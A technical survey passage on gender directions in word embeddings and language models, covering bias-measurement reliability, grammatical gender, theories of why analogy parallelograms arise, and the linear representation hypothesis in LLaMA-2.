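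The words at the two ends of each axis fit this explanation. For the original pairs, the female end had "herself", "ms", "her", "she" and "pregnant". The male end had "his" and "himself", followed by "syndergaard" (a baseball pitcher's surname), "baseball" and "pitching". After shuffling, "son", "father", "mother" and "aunt" were all at one end. So the dominant axis depends on matching each word with its counterpart. This is better evidence for a shared step than two clusters of words would be.

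However, a first axis that captures much of the variance doesn't by itself identify the concept. When Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the pairings in a list of social class pairs such as richest–poorest, the first axis captured more of the variance than it had with the original pairs.

### Sorting words that people chose

Bolukbasi and colleagues also checked the ten pairs against human judgment. They asked crowdworkers for words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress" and "menswear", and separately for words that reflect stereotypes, such as "sewing" and "football". They kept the 50 female and 50 male words that people suggested most often in each category. They then used each pair to classify these words as female or male, a task on which guessing would be right 50% of the time. With she–he, for example, a word was classified as female if its vector was closer to "she" and as male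 if it was closer to "he".

The pair herself–himself matched the crowd's judgments on 93% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotypical ones. The pair female–male matched fewer, 84% and 75%, even though it names the concept. The averages over the ten pairs were 88% and 86%.

This tests whether a direction can be used to identify a word's gender, not whether the differences are parallel. When vectors have length one, a word is closer to "she" than to "he" exactly when its dot product with she − he is positive. Two differences at a wide angle to each other can both sort the words correctly if the words lie far enough to one side or the other. The crowd's words were probably easy to sort, since people tend to suggest common words with an obvious gender.

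### How far the result depends on the pair

As a baseline for the gender pairs' mean cosine of 0.5, Zhang and colleagues drew 100,000 random sets of four words from the Google News vectors and computed the cosine between the two differences in each set. These cosines had a mean of 0.00 and a standard deviation of 0.09, so the gender pairs' mean was more than five standard deviations above chance. It is also well above the 0.295 that Fournier and colleagues found for inflections in word2vec vectors. Three of the ten gender pairs are forms of the same pronouns, but this has little effect on the average. Even if the differences for those three pairs were parallel, the other 42 of the 45 comparisons would still average 0.46.

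If every two differences have a cosine of 0.5, half of each one's squared length lies along the shared direction and the other half is specific to the pair. The pair-specific half makes measurements of gender bias less reliable when they use a single pair, as they often do. The usual score for a word like "surgeon" is its dot product with a difference such as she − he, and the word counts as female if the score is positive and male if it is negative. Two differences with a cosine of 0.5 are 60 degrees apart, so a vector that points in a random direction gets opposite signs from them a third of the time (60/180).

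The signs for real occupation words are only a little more consistent than those for random vectors. Zhang and colleagues found that switching from man–woman to king–queen changed the sign for 91 of 320 occupations, or 28%. "Surgeon" was male with she–he but female with woman–man. Only about a quarter of the occupations had the same sign for all ten pairs. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for full agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa across the ten pairs was 0.45, compared with about 0.33 expected for random vectors if the pairs' directions were 60 degrees apart.

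The result also depends on the form of the words. With she–he, "surgeon" fell on the male side and "surgeons" on the female side. Capitalising the pair, from she–he to She–He, also moved many words to the opposite side. For gal–guy, the lowercase and capitalised versions agreed at a rate close to chance; "Guy" with a capital letter is often a first name.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the pairs on two new word lists. One had 26 animal names that are gendered by definition, such as "hen" and "rooster". The other had 58 words for traits that a 1974 psychological questionnaire classed as desirable in women or in men, such as "compassionate" and "assertive". The first two columns of figures are from Bolukbasi and colleagues, and the others are Zhang and colleagues' kappas for the dot-product score.

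| Pair | Definitional words | Stereotypical words | Agreement with capitalised pair | Animals | Traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| she–he | 92% | 89% | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| her–his | 84% | 87% | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| woman–man | 90% | 83% | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Mary–John | 75% | 87% | 0.32 | 0.54 | −0.03 |
| herself–himself | 93% | 89% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| daughter–son | 93% | 91% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
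| mother–father | 91% | 85% | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| gal–guy | 85% | 85% | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| girl–boy | 90% | 86% | 0.49 | 0.54 | −0.08 |
| female–male | 84% | 75% | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

A kappa of 0.54 on the animals means that the pair sorted 20 of the 26 names correctly, and a kappa of 0.08 means 14 correct, which is about as good as guessing. Some of the errors are understandable, since "lion" can mean a male or any member of the species. On the traits, half of the pairs were at or near chance. Results were much better on the crowd's stereotypical words, so how well the direction captures stereotypes depends heavily on who writes the list.

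Du, Fang and Nguyen reached a more favourable conclusion in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* (2021). They used 23 pairs and trained embeddings on Wikipedia articles and two Reddit forums, with 32 random starting points for each combination of text and method. Most scores were fairly stable across starting points. Scores were also mostly consistent across the 23 pairs, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.7, the usual threshold for acceptable consistency.

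This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, but alpha rises with the number of items. If the scores from every two pairs have a correlation r, then for N pairs

$$\alpha = \frac{N r}{1 + (N-1)\,r}.$$

With 23 pairs, a correlation of 0.09 is enough for an alpha of 0.7. So the average over many pairs can be reliable even when individual pairs often give different results, which is a good reason to use an average direction instead of she − he.

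Du and colleagues found low agreement between three rules for computing a bias score. Two of the rules are versions of the dot product, and the third counts how many of a word's 100 nearest neighbours lean male or female. Part of the disagreement may come from differences in scale, since the scores from any two rules had a correlation of at least 0.84.

The choice of words can change a study's conclusion. Antoniak and Mimno collected 178 word lists from 18 earlier papers on bias. The lists covered many topics, including race and social class, though Du and colleagues mistakenly describe them as 178 gender pairs. The lists for "female" ranged from "woman, girl, she" to "lady, nun, heroine" and even "baker, counselor, nanny". Antoniak and Mimno compared several of the "female" lists with a set of unpleasant words, in embeddings trained on book reviews. The lists gave similar results for reviews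 of romance novels, but the results varied widely for history and biography, so a researcher who asked which genre portrays women more negatively could get different answers from different lists.

### A straight line or a curve?

All of this assumes that gender lies along a straight line, or at least in a flat subspace. Vargas and Cotterell (2020) tested this in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation* using kernel methods, which in effect map each word vector into a space with many more dimensions. A flat subspace there can correspond to a curved surface in the original space. They computed the principal axes of the gender pairs in the larger space, removed them from the word vectors, and measured how much gender bias was left. If gender followed a curve, this should have removed more bias than removing a straight direction.

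Non-linear methods removed gender bias no better than linear removal did. One test counted the male words among each occupation's 100 nearest neighbours and correlated the count with the occupation's original score on he − she. In the Google News vectors, the correlation was 0.740 before removal, 0.675 after linear removal, and between 0.675 and 0.708 after three kinds of non-linear removal. The results in GloVe vectors were similar. Vargas and Cotterell conclude that a linear subspace is a suitable assumption, but add that another non-linear method might do better.

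The test slightly favours the straight line because it defines a word's original bias by its cosine with he − she, which is itself a straight direction. Both kinds of removal also left most of the correlation in place, so the tie is stronger evidence against these particular curves than for the idea that a line captures everything about gender.

Ethayarajh (2019), in *Rotate King to get Queen*, questioned the parallelogram model's assumption that the change from male to female is a shift, which adds the same vector to every word. A rotation turns every vector around the origin, so the step depends on where a word starts. For example, a quarter turn takes (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (0, 1) to (−1, 0), and these two steps are perpendicular. If gender worked this way, the same rotation would relate some pairs of words whose differences are not parallel.

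For each relation in the word2vec paper's test set, Ethayarajh averaged the differences between the paired words' vectors and added the average to the GloVe vectors of 2,000 random words. Ethayarajh then computed the rotation (possibly with a reflection) and the general linear map (multiplication by any matrix) that most closely reproduced this shift, and tested whether each of the three methods led from the first word of a pair to the second. Averaged over 14 relations, the shift was right 78.2% of the time, the rotation 76.1% and the general linear map 79.8%. In the family category, which consists of male–female pairs, all three scored 91.3%, or 21 out of 23 pairs.

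Since Ethayarajh fitted the rotation and the matrix to imitate the shift, their success doesn't count against a male-to-female direction. A matrix can imitate a shift when the word vectors have something in common. Suppose that every word vector x has a dot product of about 1 with some fixed vector m. Then the linear map

$$x \mapsto x + (m \cdot x)\, b$$

adds approximately b to every word. In 300 dimensions a shift takes 300 numbers to describe and a matrix takes 90,000, so where all three are equally accurate, as they are for gender, the shift is the simpler description. Ethayarajh's result matters more for networks that take word embeddings as input. They could learn to get from "king" to "queen" by multiplying by a matrix, without ever adding a gender vector.

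### Definition, association and grammar

A direction from male to female words may represent stereotypes as well as gender. The female side of Bolukbasi and colleagues' direction includes both "queen", which is female by definition, and "nurse", which is female only by stereotype. The crowd test gave nearly the same accuracy for definitional and stereotypical words, so a word's side of the direction is of little use in telling whether its gender association comes from its definition or from a stereotype.

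Differences between ungendered words can also align with the direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues searched for word pairs whose difference was nearly parallel to she − he. Of the top 150 pairs, at least half of the crowdworkers judged 72 to be appropriate gender analogies, such as queen–king, and 29 to be stereotypes, such as sewing–carpentry.

To separate gender-specific words such as "queen" from words such as "nurse", Bolukbasi and colleagues needed a second classifier. They used dictionary definitions to pick 218 gender-specific words out of about 26,000 and trained a linear classifier to tell them from the rest. Its accuracy was 95% when both groups counted equally. The distinction between "queen" and "nurse" is therefore largely present in the embedding, but along a different direction from the one between "queen" and "king". The classifier did less well at finding gender-specific words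 in the whole vocabulary, where they make up less than 1% of words. Its F-score, which penalises both missed words and false alarms, was 0.63 out of 1.

The word "male" is on the female side of the direction, though not as far as "female". Bolukbasi and colleagues speculate that this comes from phrases such as "male nurse". The two words are still in the right order, but a single word's position also depends on the words that appear around it, and a position of zero doesn't mean the word is neutral.

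For ordinary occupations the effect is fairly small. Bolukbasi and colleagues report an average absolute cosine of 0.08 between 327 occupations and the gender direction. Random vectors in 300 dimensions would average about 0.05, and the uneven spread of real word vectors could raise that figure, though Bolukbasi and colleagues call 0.08 substantial. The occupations' positions also agree with other measurements, which is better evidence that the positions are meaningful. Positions on she − he had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the crowd's ratings of how stereotypical each occupation was, and of 0.81 with positions in a GloVe embedding trained on different text.

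In languages with grammatical gender, a male-to-female direction can also reflect grammar. Every Spanish noun is masculine or feminine, including the words for objects, and articles and adjectives change to match. Embeddings are learned from neighbouring words, so they easily pick up grammatical gender. *Quantifying the Semantic Core of Gender Systems* (2019) kept grammatical gender out of its noun meanings by taking them from embeddings of languages without it, such as Turkish and Japanese.

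Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, estimated separate directions for male or female meaning and for grammatical gender. For meaning, they used the first principal axis of differences such as mujer–hombre (woman–man), as Bolukbasi and colleagues had done for English. For grammatical gender, they collected about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine nouns. Most of these nouns have no counterpart of the other gender to subtract, so they used linear discriminant analysis, which finds the direction that best separates two groups. The resulting direction predicted the grammatical gender of held-out nouns with 92% accuracy in Spanish and 83% in French.

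The cosine between the two directions was 0.389, an angle of about 67 degrees. Some overlap is expected because "mujer" is feminine in both meaning and grammar. The figure is only a rough guide, because one direction consists of a probe's weights and the other comes from differences between words. Taken at face value, it means about 15% of the squared length of the first direction lies along the grammatical one.

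Zhou and colleagues subtracted that part and plotted a sample of Spanish words on the two directions. Most words for objects, such as "map" and "spoon", were now close to zero on the semantic direction. The male and female forms of each occupation, such as "enfermero" and "enfermera" (nurse), were on opposite sides of zero, with the female forms further from it.

*Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings* (2020) reports that grammatical gender affected words' positions more than the associations between topics and gender that bias studies usually look for. Replacing every word in the training text with its dictionary form, which removes many gendered endings, may weaken both effects.

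## Why would training make such differences parallel?

Word2vec only learns to predict neighbouring words, so nothing in its training requires parallel differences. Most explanations therefore rely on patterns in the text. If replacing a male word with its female counterpart changes the neighbouring words in the same way for every pair, and the vectors reflect that change, the differences between the paired vectors must match. Another explanation, for language models, is based on gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its errors.

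### From equal odds to equal differences

Suppose that "she" is ten times as likely to appear near "queen" as near "king", and also ten times as likely near "woman" as near "man". "Throne" might be equally common near "king" and "queen", and equally rare near "man" and "woman". If the ratios match in this way for every word w in the vocabulary, then

$$\frac{p(w\mid \text{queen})}{p(w\mid \text{king})} = \frac{p(w\mid \text{woman})}{p(w\mid \text{man})}.$$

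The developers of GloVe conjectured in 2014 that analogies correspond to equal ratios. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, proved this for an idealised word2vec. The proof uses pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which measures how much more often two words appear together than chance would predict:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,x) = \log\frac{p(w,x)}{p(w)\,p(x)} = \log\frac{p(w\mid x)}{p(w)}.$$

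During training, word2vec keeps two vectors for each word x: v(x) for the word itself and c(x) for the word as a neighbour of others. Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that if training could fit the data perfectly, it would give

$$c(w)\cdot v(x) = \mathrm{PMI}(w,x) - \log k,$$

where k is the number of random word pairs that training uses as counterexamples for each real pair. Taking logarithms of the equal ratios gives

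$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,\text{queen}) - \mathrm{PMI}(w,\text{king}) = \mathrm{PMI}(w,\text{woman}) - \mathrm{PMI}(w,\text{man}).$$

Replacing each PMI with its dot product cancels log k and leaves

$$c(w)\cdot\big[(v(\text{queen})-v(\text{king}))-(v(\text{woman})-v(\text{man}))\big] = 0 \quad\text{for every } w.$$

The vector in square brackets is perpendicular to every neighbour vector. If the neighbour vectors span the whole space, only the zero vector is perpendicular to them all, so the two differences are equal. The steps also work in reverse, so equal differences imply equal ratios.

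Neither premise holds exactly for real text. "Babysit" separates "grandmother" from "grandfather" more than it separates other pairs, so its ratios don't match. And 300 numbers per word can't reproduce a table with a row and a column for every word in a large vocabulary. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues (2025) ask how nearly equal the ratios are and how many dimensions the argument needs. A 2016 theory by Arora and colleagues assumed that word vectors spread evenly in all directions, which would make all the principal axes equally important. Korchinski and colleagues found that the importance of the axes varies widely in Wikipedia data.

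### A condition on the four words alone

Ethayarajh and colleagues also looked for a condition that involves only the words in the analogy. It uses a quantity they call the co-occurrence shifted PMI:

$$\mathrm{csPMI}(x,y) = \mathrm{PMI}(x,y) + \log p(x,y).$$

Their theorem assumes a perfect fit, and also that v(x) and c(x) are proportional and that every word has the same probability ρ of appearing near another occurrence of itself. The distance between two words then depends only on their csPMI:

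$$a\,\lVert v(x)-v(y)\rVert^2 = 2\log\rho - \mathrm{csPMI}(x,y),$$

where a is a positive constant. According to the theorem, the male–female differences are equal exactly when three conditions hold:

- csPMI is the same for every male–female pair.
- For any two pairs, csPMI is the same for the two male words as for the two female words, for example king–man and queen–woman.
- The four words of any two pairs lie in one plane.

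The first two conditions make opposite sides of the figure equally long. The third is there because equal opposite sides don't guarantee a parallelogram in more than two dimensions, as Allen and Hospedales (2019) point out in *Analogies Explained*.

The three conditions don't guarantee a parallelogram even in a plane. If king is at (0, 0), queen at (3, 1), man at (1, 1) and woman at (4, 0), opposite sides are equally long, but queen − king is (3, 1) and woman − man is (3, −1), which are 37 degrees apart. The three conditions are therefore necessary but not sufficient, whereas the equal-ratio condition is sufficient.

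Ethayarajh and colleagues tested the theory on 14 categories from the word2vec paper's test set. Categories in which csPMI varied more from pair to pair had lower accuracy, with a correlation of −0.70. But the male–female pairs (the family category) had an accuracy of 84%, even though their csPMI had a variance of 2.9, compared with a variance of 0.35 for well-known capitals. A variance of 2.9 on a logarithmic scale means that the underlying quantity typically differs from its average by a factor of about five. So the male–female pairs were far from meeting the condition, yet most of them passed the analogy test. csPMI was also only loosely related to distance, with a correlation of about 0.5 in absolute value for random word pairs.

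### What makes the parallelogram only approximate

Allen and Hospedales start from paraphrase. "King" paraphrases the set {man, royal} if the words near "king" are distributed like the words near places where "man" and "royal" both appear. In the same sense, the analogy requires {queen, man} to paraphrase {king, woman}. For each neighbouring word c, the gap between the PMI of "queen" and the value that the parallelogram predicts is

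$$\mathrm{PMI}(c,\text{queen}) - \big[\mathrm{PMI}(c,\text{king}) - \mathrm{PMI}(c,\text{man}) + \mathrm{PMI}(c,\text{woman})\big] = \epsilon_c + \delta_c - \tau,$$

with

$$\epsilon_c = \log\frac{p(c\mid \text{queen},\text{man})}{p(c\mid \text{king},\text{woman})},$$

$$\delta_c = \log\frac{p(\text{king},\text{woman}\mid c)}{p(\text{king}\mid c)\,p(\text{woman}\mid c)} - \log\frac{p(\text{queen},\text{man}\mid c)}{p(\text{queen}\mid c)\,p(\text{man}\mid c)},$$

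and τ the same expression as δ without the condition on c.

The paraphrase error ε is small if the same words tend to appear near "queen" and "man" together as near "king" and "woman" together. The terms δ and τ are zero if "king" goes with "woman" as strongly as "queen" goes with "man", both in general and near each word c.

When multiplied out, the terms add up to the logarithm of the mismatch between the two ratios in the equal-odds condition. The equation therefore holds for any four words, even if they form no analogy. It is useful because it splits the mismatch into parts that have a meaning.

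It also explains why analogies should work better than plain sums such as "US + currency = dollar", an example from Allen (2022), *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation*. In a sum, the dependence between the added words has no counterpart on the other side of the equation, so it can cancel only by chance, and log k doesn't cancel.

There is little evidence that the errors are small. Allen and Hospedales plotted them for king − man + woman in one small corpus, where the total error was smallest for "queen". Ethayarajh and colleagues object that Allen and Hospedales's paper has no systematic test.

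### Words as bundles of attributes

Korchinski and colleagues derive the equal odds from a model of text. Each word is a list of d attributes, such as royal or not and male or female, each equal to +1 or −1. In the simplest version, attribute k multiplies the rate at which two words appear together by 1 + s if the words have the same value for it and by 1 − s if they differ, where s is the attribute's strength, between 0 and 1. The attributes act independently. Since "king" and "queen" differ only in gender, the ratio of their rates near a word w depends only on the gender of w, as does the ratio for "man" and "woman".

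For an example with numbers, let royalty have strength 0.5 and gender 0.2. "Man" and "woman" agree on royalty and differ in gender, so they appear together 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 times as often as chance. The full table is:

| | man | woman | king | queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| woman | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| king | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| queen | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

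The task is to find a vector for each word so that the dot products reproduce this table. The solution comes from the table's eigenvectors, which are patterns that multiplication by the table rescales without changing their shape. For instance, multiplying the table by the gender pattern (−1, 1, −1, 1) gives 0.8 times the same pattern. The scale factor is the eigenvalue. Each pattern supplies one coordinate, whose size is half the square root of its eigenvalue:

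| Pattern | Eigenvalue | man | woman | king | queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| constant | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| royalty | 2 | −0.71 | −0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| gender | 0.8 | −0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.45 |
| royalty × gender | 0.4 | 0.32 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0.32 |

An embedding with fewer dimensions keeps only the patterns with the largest eigenvalues. With two dimensions, "man" and "woman" are both at (1, −0.71), and "king" and "queen" are both at (1, 0.71), so both male–female differences are zero and the gender axis is lost. A third dimension restores the gender axis. Woman − man and queen − king are then both (0, 0, 0.89), so the four words form a parallelogram.

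Korchinski and colleagues stop their example there. Adding a fourth dimension reproduces the table exactly, but the vectors no longer form a parallelogram. The differences become (0, 0, 0.89, −0.63) and (0, 0, 0.89, 0.63), and their cosine is only 1/3. In general, the cosine is (1 − s)/(1 + s), where s is the strength of royalty.

This is consistent with the equal-odds proof, which applies to vectors that reproduce the logarithms of such ratios. The logarithm turns the product of the attributes' factors into a sum, so the royalty × gender pattern never arises. In the attribute model, the differences are exactly equal whatever the attributes' strengths, provided the embedding has enough dimensions for every attribute. In simulations with eight attributes, embeddings of the logarithms solved every analogy once they had eight dimensions.

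Without the logarithm, analogies are near-perfect only if the strengths are small and similar, and the embedding has at most d + 1 dimensions. The strengths must be similar because the product of two large strengths can be larger than a small one. If two attributes each have a strength of 0.9, the product is 0.81, so their combined pattern would get a dimension before gender with a strength of 0.2.

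The assumption that every combination of attributes has a word is false, but this doesn't matter much. With 12 attributes there are 4,096 possible words. Korchinski and colleagues deleted 85% of them at random and added noise to the rest of the table, and accuracy remained excellent.

They also allowed words to be neutral on an attribute, as "table" is on gender. The male–female contrast remained, and a separate direction appeared between gendered and neutral words. This fits Bolukbasi and colleagues' finding that the direction separating "queen" from "nurse" differs from the one separating "queen" from "king".

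To compare the model with real text, Korchinski and colleagues counted how often the words in a 10,000-word vocabulary appear together in Wikipedia, and built embeddings directly from the eigenvectors. On the word2vec paper's analogy questions, embeddings based on the logarithms were more accurate than those based on the raw ratios, as the model predicts. The accuracy of the logarithm-based embeddings levelled off with more dimensions.

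They then set the entries for the analogy pairs, such as king–queen, to zero, as if the two words appeared together no more often than by chance. Accuracy barely fell. In the model with 12 attributes, these entries make up 4,096 of nearly 17 million, too few to move the main eigenvectors. The difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" therefore comes from how the two words relate to the rest of the vocabulary. This makes csPMI an unlikely cause of parallel differences, since it depends on how often the words of the analogy appear together.

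### Two routes for language models

Since a language model scores each token by the dot product of its unembedding vector γ(y) with the last hidden state λ(x), the log-odds of two tokens depend on a difference vector:

$$\log\frac{p(\text{queen}\mid x)}{p(\text{king}\mid x)} = \lambda(x)\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})\big).$$

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) builds on this with a model in which a text determines some yes-or-no concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines royalty but not gender, and the next word determines both.

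Jiang and colleagues first give a version of the equal-odds argument. If the model gives the same odds of female to male whenever a text leaves gender open, whatever the other concepts are, then queen − king and woman − man have the same dot product with the hidden state of every such text. The two differences must therefore agree in the part of the space that these hidden states span, though they may differ outside it. The equal-odds condition, which they call restrictive, holds if gender is independent of all other concepts in the training text, but fails if queens are rarer relative to kings than women are relative to men.

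Their second route uses texts that settle gender. After a text that calls for a female word, the odds of "king" against "queen" should be close to zero. The formula for the odds contains an exponential, which never reaches zero, so training can always reduce the error a little by making the difference longer. For the difference Δ between the female and male word of one pair, Jiang and colleagues isolate this part of the training error:

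$$L(\Delta) = \exp(-\Delta\cdot\lambda_F) + \exp(\Delta\cdot\lambda_M),$$

where λ with subscript F or M is the hidden state for a text that settles only that the next word is female or male. The same two hidden states appear in the error for every pair, so every difference faces the same problem. If the hidden states are held fixed, gradient descent lengthens each Δ without limit and turns it towards the direction that separates the two hidden states by the widest margin. Whatever distinguished the pairs at the start becomes negligible next to the growing shared part, and the cosine between any two differences tends to 1.

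A further theorem covers the case where the hidden states change too, provided that all the vectors start out perpendicular to each other and equally long. The differences between tokens then also line up with the difference between the two hidden states.

These results hold in the limit of endless training. The gradient shrinks exponentially as the differences grow, so the length of the differences increases only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of steps. Training of a real model may therefore end well short of full alignment. The theorems also cover only one part of the training error.

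Jiang and colleagues simulated data with three to seven concepts, random dependencies between them and random probabilities. Differences between unembedding vectors for the same concept had an average cosine of at least 0.97, even though nothing in the data ensured matching odds. The researchers also compared hidden states in the language model LLaMA-2 for French and Spanish versions of the same passages with differences between tokens. Matching concepts aligned best, but the cosines were far lower than in the simulations.

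### Parallelograms from economy

Trained vectors have fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has words, and this can itself force a parallelogram. In *Exact Semantic Readout from Compressed Vector Representations*, Quigley (2026) asks how few dimensions suffice for a linear formula to return exactly 1 for every word with a feature and exactly 0 for every other word.

Take four entries and two features. In the order queen, king, woman, man, "royal" has the values (1, 1, 0, 0) and "female" has (1, 0, 1, 0). Quigley's formulas must also be able to return the constant (1, 1, 1, 1). These three rows are independent, so three dimensions are the minimum. But four vectors in three dimensions always satisfy some equation

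$$c_1\,\text{queen} + c_2\,\text{king} + c_3\,\text{woman} + c_4\,\text{man} = 0$$

in which the coefficients aren't all zero. Applying the three formulas to this equation gives

$$c_1 + c_2 = 0,\qquad c_1 + c_3 = 0,\qquad c_1 + c_2 + c_3 + c_4 = 0.$$

The only solution, up to scale, is (1, −1, −1, 1), so queen − king = woman − man. In four dimensions the vectors could be linearly independent, and then they would not have to form a parallelogram.

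Quigley says this doesn't account for analogies in trained embeddings, because those aren't exact. In GloVe and word2vec, no feature from two standard lexicons had an exact formula. On a scale where 0 is exact and 1 is no better than a constant, the median error was between 0.51 and 0.89. Linear probes still separated words with a feature from words without it very well, with a median area under the curve of 0.95 to 0.96.

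### Where the theories expect failure

Analogies should hold less well for rare words, because training fits their statistics less closely and a few chance occurrences can change the ratios. In Ethayarajh and colleagues' test, accuracy was 95% for well-known capitals, which appeared with their countries a median of about 3,400 times in Wikipedia, and 9% for currencies, which appeared with theirs a median of 19 times. Lee and colleagues describe a similar result from 2025 for facts consisting of a subject, a relation and an object. Linear relations tended to emerge only when the items often appeared together in the training data. Words with several meanings are a problem at any frequency, because their counts mix all the meanings. For this reason, Ethayarajh and colleagues doubt that "open is to closed as high is to low" would hold.

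The attribute model and the matching-odds route both assume that attributes are independent, an assumption that correlated attributes violate. If being royal changes how gender affects the neighbouring words, the logarithms again contain a royalty × gender pattern, and the two differences become less parallel, as they did in the four-dimensional example.

Jiang and colleagues found a related failure when training texts that determined one of two concepts always determined the other. For example, if the two concepts are royalty and gender, and a third is age, the male–female difference for older royals is parallel to the one for younger royals but not to the one for commoners, so the model would have no single male-to-female direction.

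An embedding with too few dimensions loses weak attributes altogether, as the two-dimensional example lost gender. If it has too many, it starts to reproduce noise, and in Korchinski and colleagues' simulations analogies eventually failed.

According to Nava and Wyart's *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026), theory predicts parallelograms for two-valued attributes, but circles or map-like surfaces for continuous ones, such as the time of year or latitude. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) develops the theory for continuous attributes.

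Temperature seems to behave this way. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) obtained vectors from the language model gemma-2-2b for 18 water words, such as "ice" and "boiling water", and for 131 Celsius temperatures. The steps from colder to warmer had a mean cosine of 0.16 among the water words, 0.24 among the temperatures and 0.07 between matching steps in the two sets, so there was no single "warmer" direction. But the angles among the water steps resembled the angles among the temperature steps, with a rank correlation of 0.62, compared with 0.31 after shuffling. Cowley and colleagues suggest that temperature follows a curve in each set.

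### The model or its text?

For word embeddings, the text is enough to explain the parallel differences. Allen and Hospedales' equation applies to the columns of the PMI table before any training, and Korchinski and colleagues got analogies from Wikipedia counts without a neural network. Word2vec compresses structure that is already in the text.

Nava and Wyart extend the point to a language model. Words close together in a taxonomy, such as "bird" and "animal", appear together more often. From this alone, Nava and Wyart predict that the main axes of an embedding will separate plants from animals before they separate birds from fish. They found this pattern in word2vec embeddings and in the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B. They conclude that the pattern need not reflect a special mechanism for handling hierarchies. Similarly, a male-to-female direction need not reflect a special mechanism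 for handling gender.

The gradient-descent explanation gives the training procedure a larger role. In Jiang and colleagues' simulations, differences became parallel even when the data had random dependencies, so training can add alignment that doesn't follow from the odds in the text. But those simulations had at most seven concepts and a separate vector for every combination. A fair test for a real model would compare how parallel its differences are with how parallel they are in an embedding built from counts of the same training text. Only alignment beyond that baseline would be evidence that the model adds something.

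## Does a language model's output vocabulary contain the direction?

In LLaMA-2, the differences between the output vectors of male words and their female counterparts align more closely than the differences between those of random words. Park and colleagues showed this in the paper that formalized the linear representation hypothesis, but they used only 11 male–female pairs and reported the alignment in histograms, without an average cosine. Their best-known result, in which adding a vector changes the next word from "king" to "queen", is weaker evidence than it looks because much of it follows from the formula for the model's output.

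Park and colleagues tested the unembedding vectors of the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. The model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each with an unembedding vector of 4,096 numbers.

### Why a shared difference works as a probe

Veitch (2023), in *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, recalls setting aside whether the linear representation hypothesis is true to work out what it means. The paper's definition uses pairs of words that differ in only one concept, such as "king" and "queen". A concept has a direction γ̄ in the unembedding space if, for every such pair, the difference between the two words' vectors is a positive multiple of γ̄.

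To get probabilities from scores, the model applies the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each token's score and divides by the sum over all tokens. That sum cancels in a ratio of two probabilities, which is why the log-odds of "queen" over "king" are the dot product of the last hidden state λ(x) with queen − king, as in the previous section. If queen − king is αγ̄, where α is a positive number that depends on the pair, then

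$$\log\frac{p(\text{queen}\mid x)}{p(\text{king}\mid x)} = \alpha\,\lambda(x)\cdot\bar\gamma.$$

This is a linear probe for gender with weights γ̄. It comes from the word pairs alone, so unlike a trained probe, it can't pick up correlates of gender from a set of example texts.

The log-odds of any two tokens, including "queen" and "cheese", are linear in the hidden state whether or not the hypothesis is true. The hypothesis adds that the vector differences for all male–female pairs share a single direction. Suppose queen − king is 2γ̄ and woman − man is 3γ̄. In a text where λ(x) · γ̄ is 0.5, the log-odds are 1 and 1.5, so "queen" is 2.7 times as likely as "king" and "woman" is 4.5 times as likely as "man". The second log-odds must be 1.5 times the first in every other text as well.

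That can't be exactly right for real language. Park and colleagues later used the text "In the deck of cards, alongside the queen is the", which calls for "king". If the log-odds of "queen" over "king" are −5 there, those of "woman" over "man" would have to be −7.5, making "man" about 1,800 times as likely as "woman", though nothing in the text justifies such a strong preference. A model that predicts such texts well can't keep the two differences exactly proportional, so the definition can hold only approximately.

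### Why the angle depends on the coordinates

"Approximately parallel" is harder to define than "parallel" because the angles between unembedding vectors can change without affecting the model's predictions. If we double the first entry of every unembedding vector and halve the first entry of every last hidden state, the dot product of each unembedding vector with each hidden state stays the same, so the predictions do too. But the unembedding vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular, become (2, 1) and (2, −1). These have a dot product of 3 and squared lengths of 5, so their cosine is 0.6.

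Park and colleagues give the general form. For any invertible matrix A and any fixed vector β, the changes

$$\gamma(y)\to A\,\gamma(y)+\beta,\qquad \lambda(x)\to A^{-\top}\lambda(x)$$

leave every probability as it was. The vector β adds the same amount to every token's score, and the softmax cancels it. Training rewards the model only for its probabilities, so the training objective can't tell these versions apart.

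Yao and colleagues point out that exactly parallel differences stay parallel after multiplication by A. If one difference is twice another, for example, it remains twice the other. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a related 2024 theorem that, under certain conditions, a linear property holds either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none of them.

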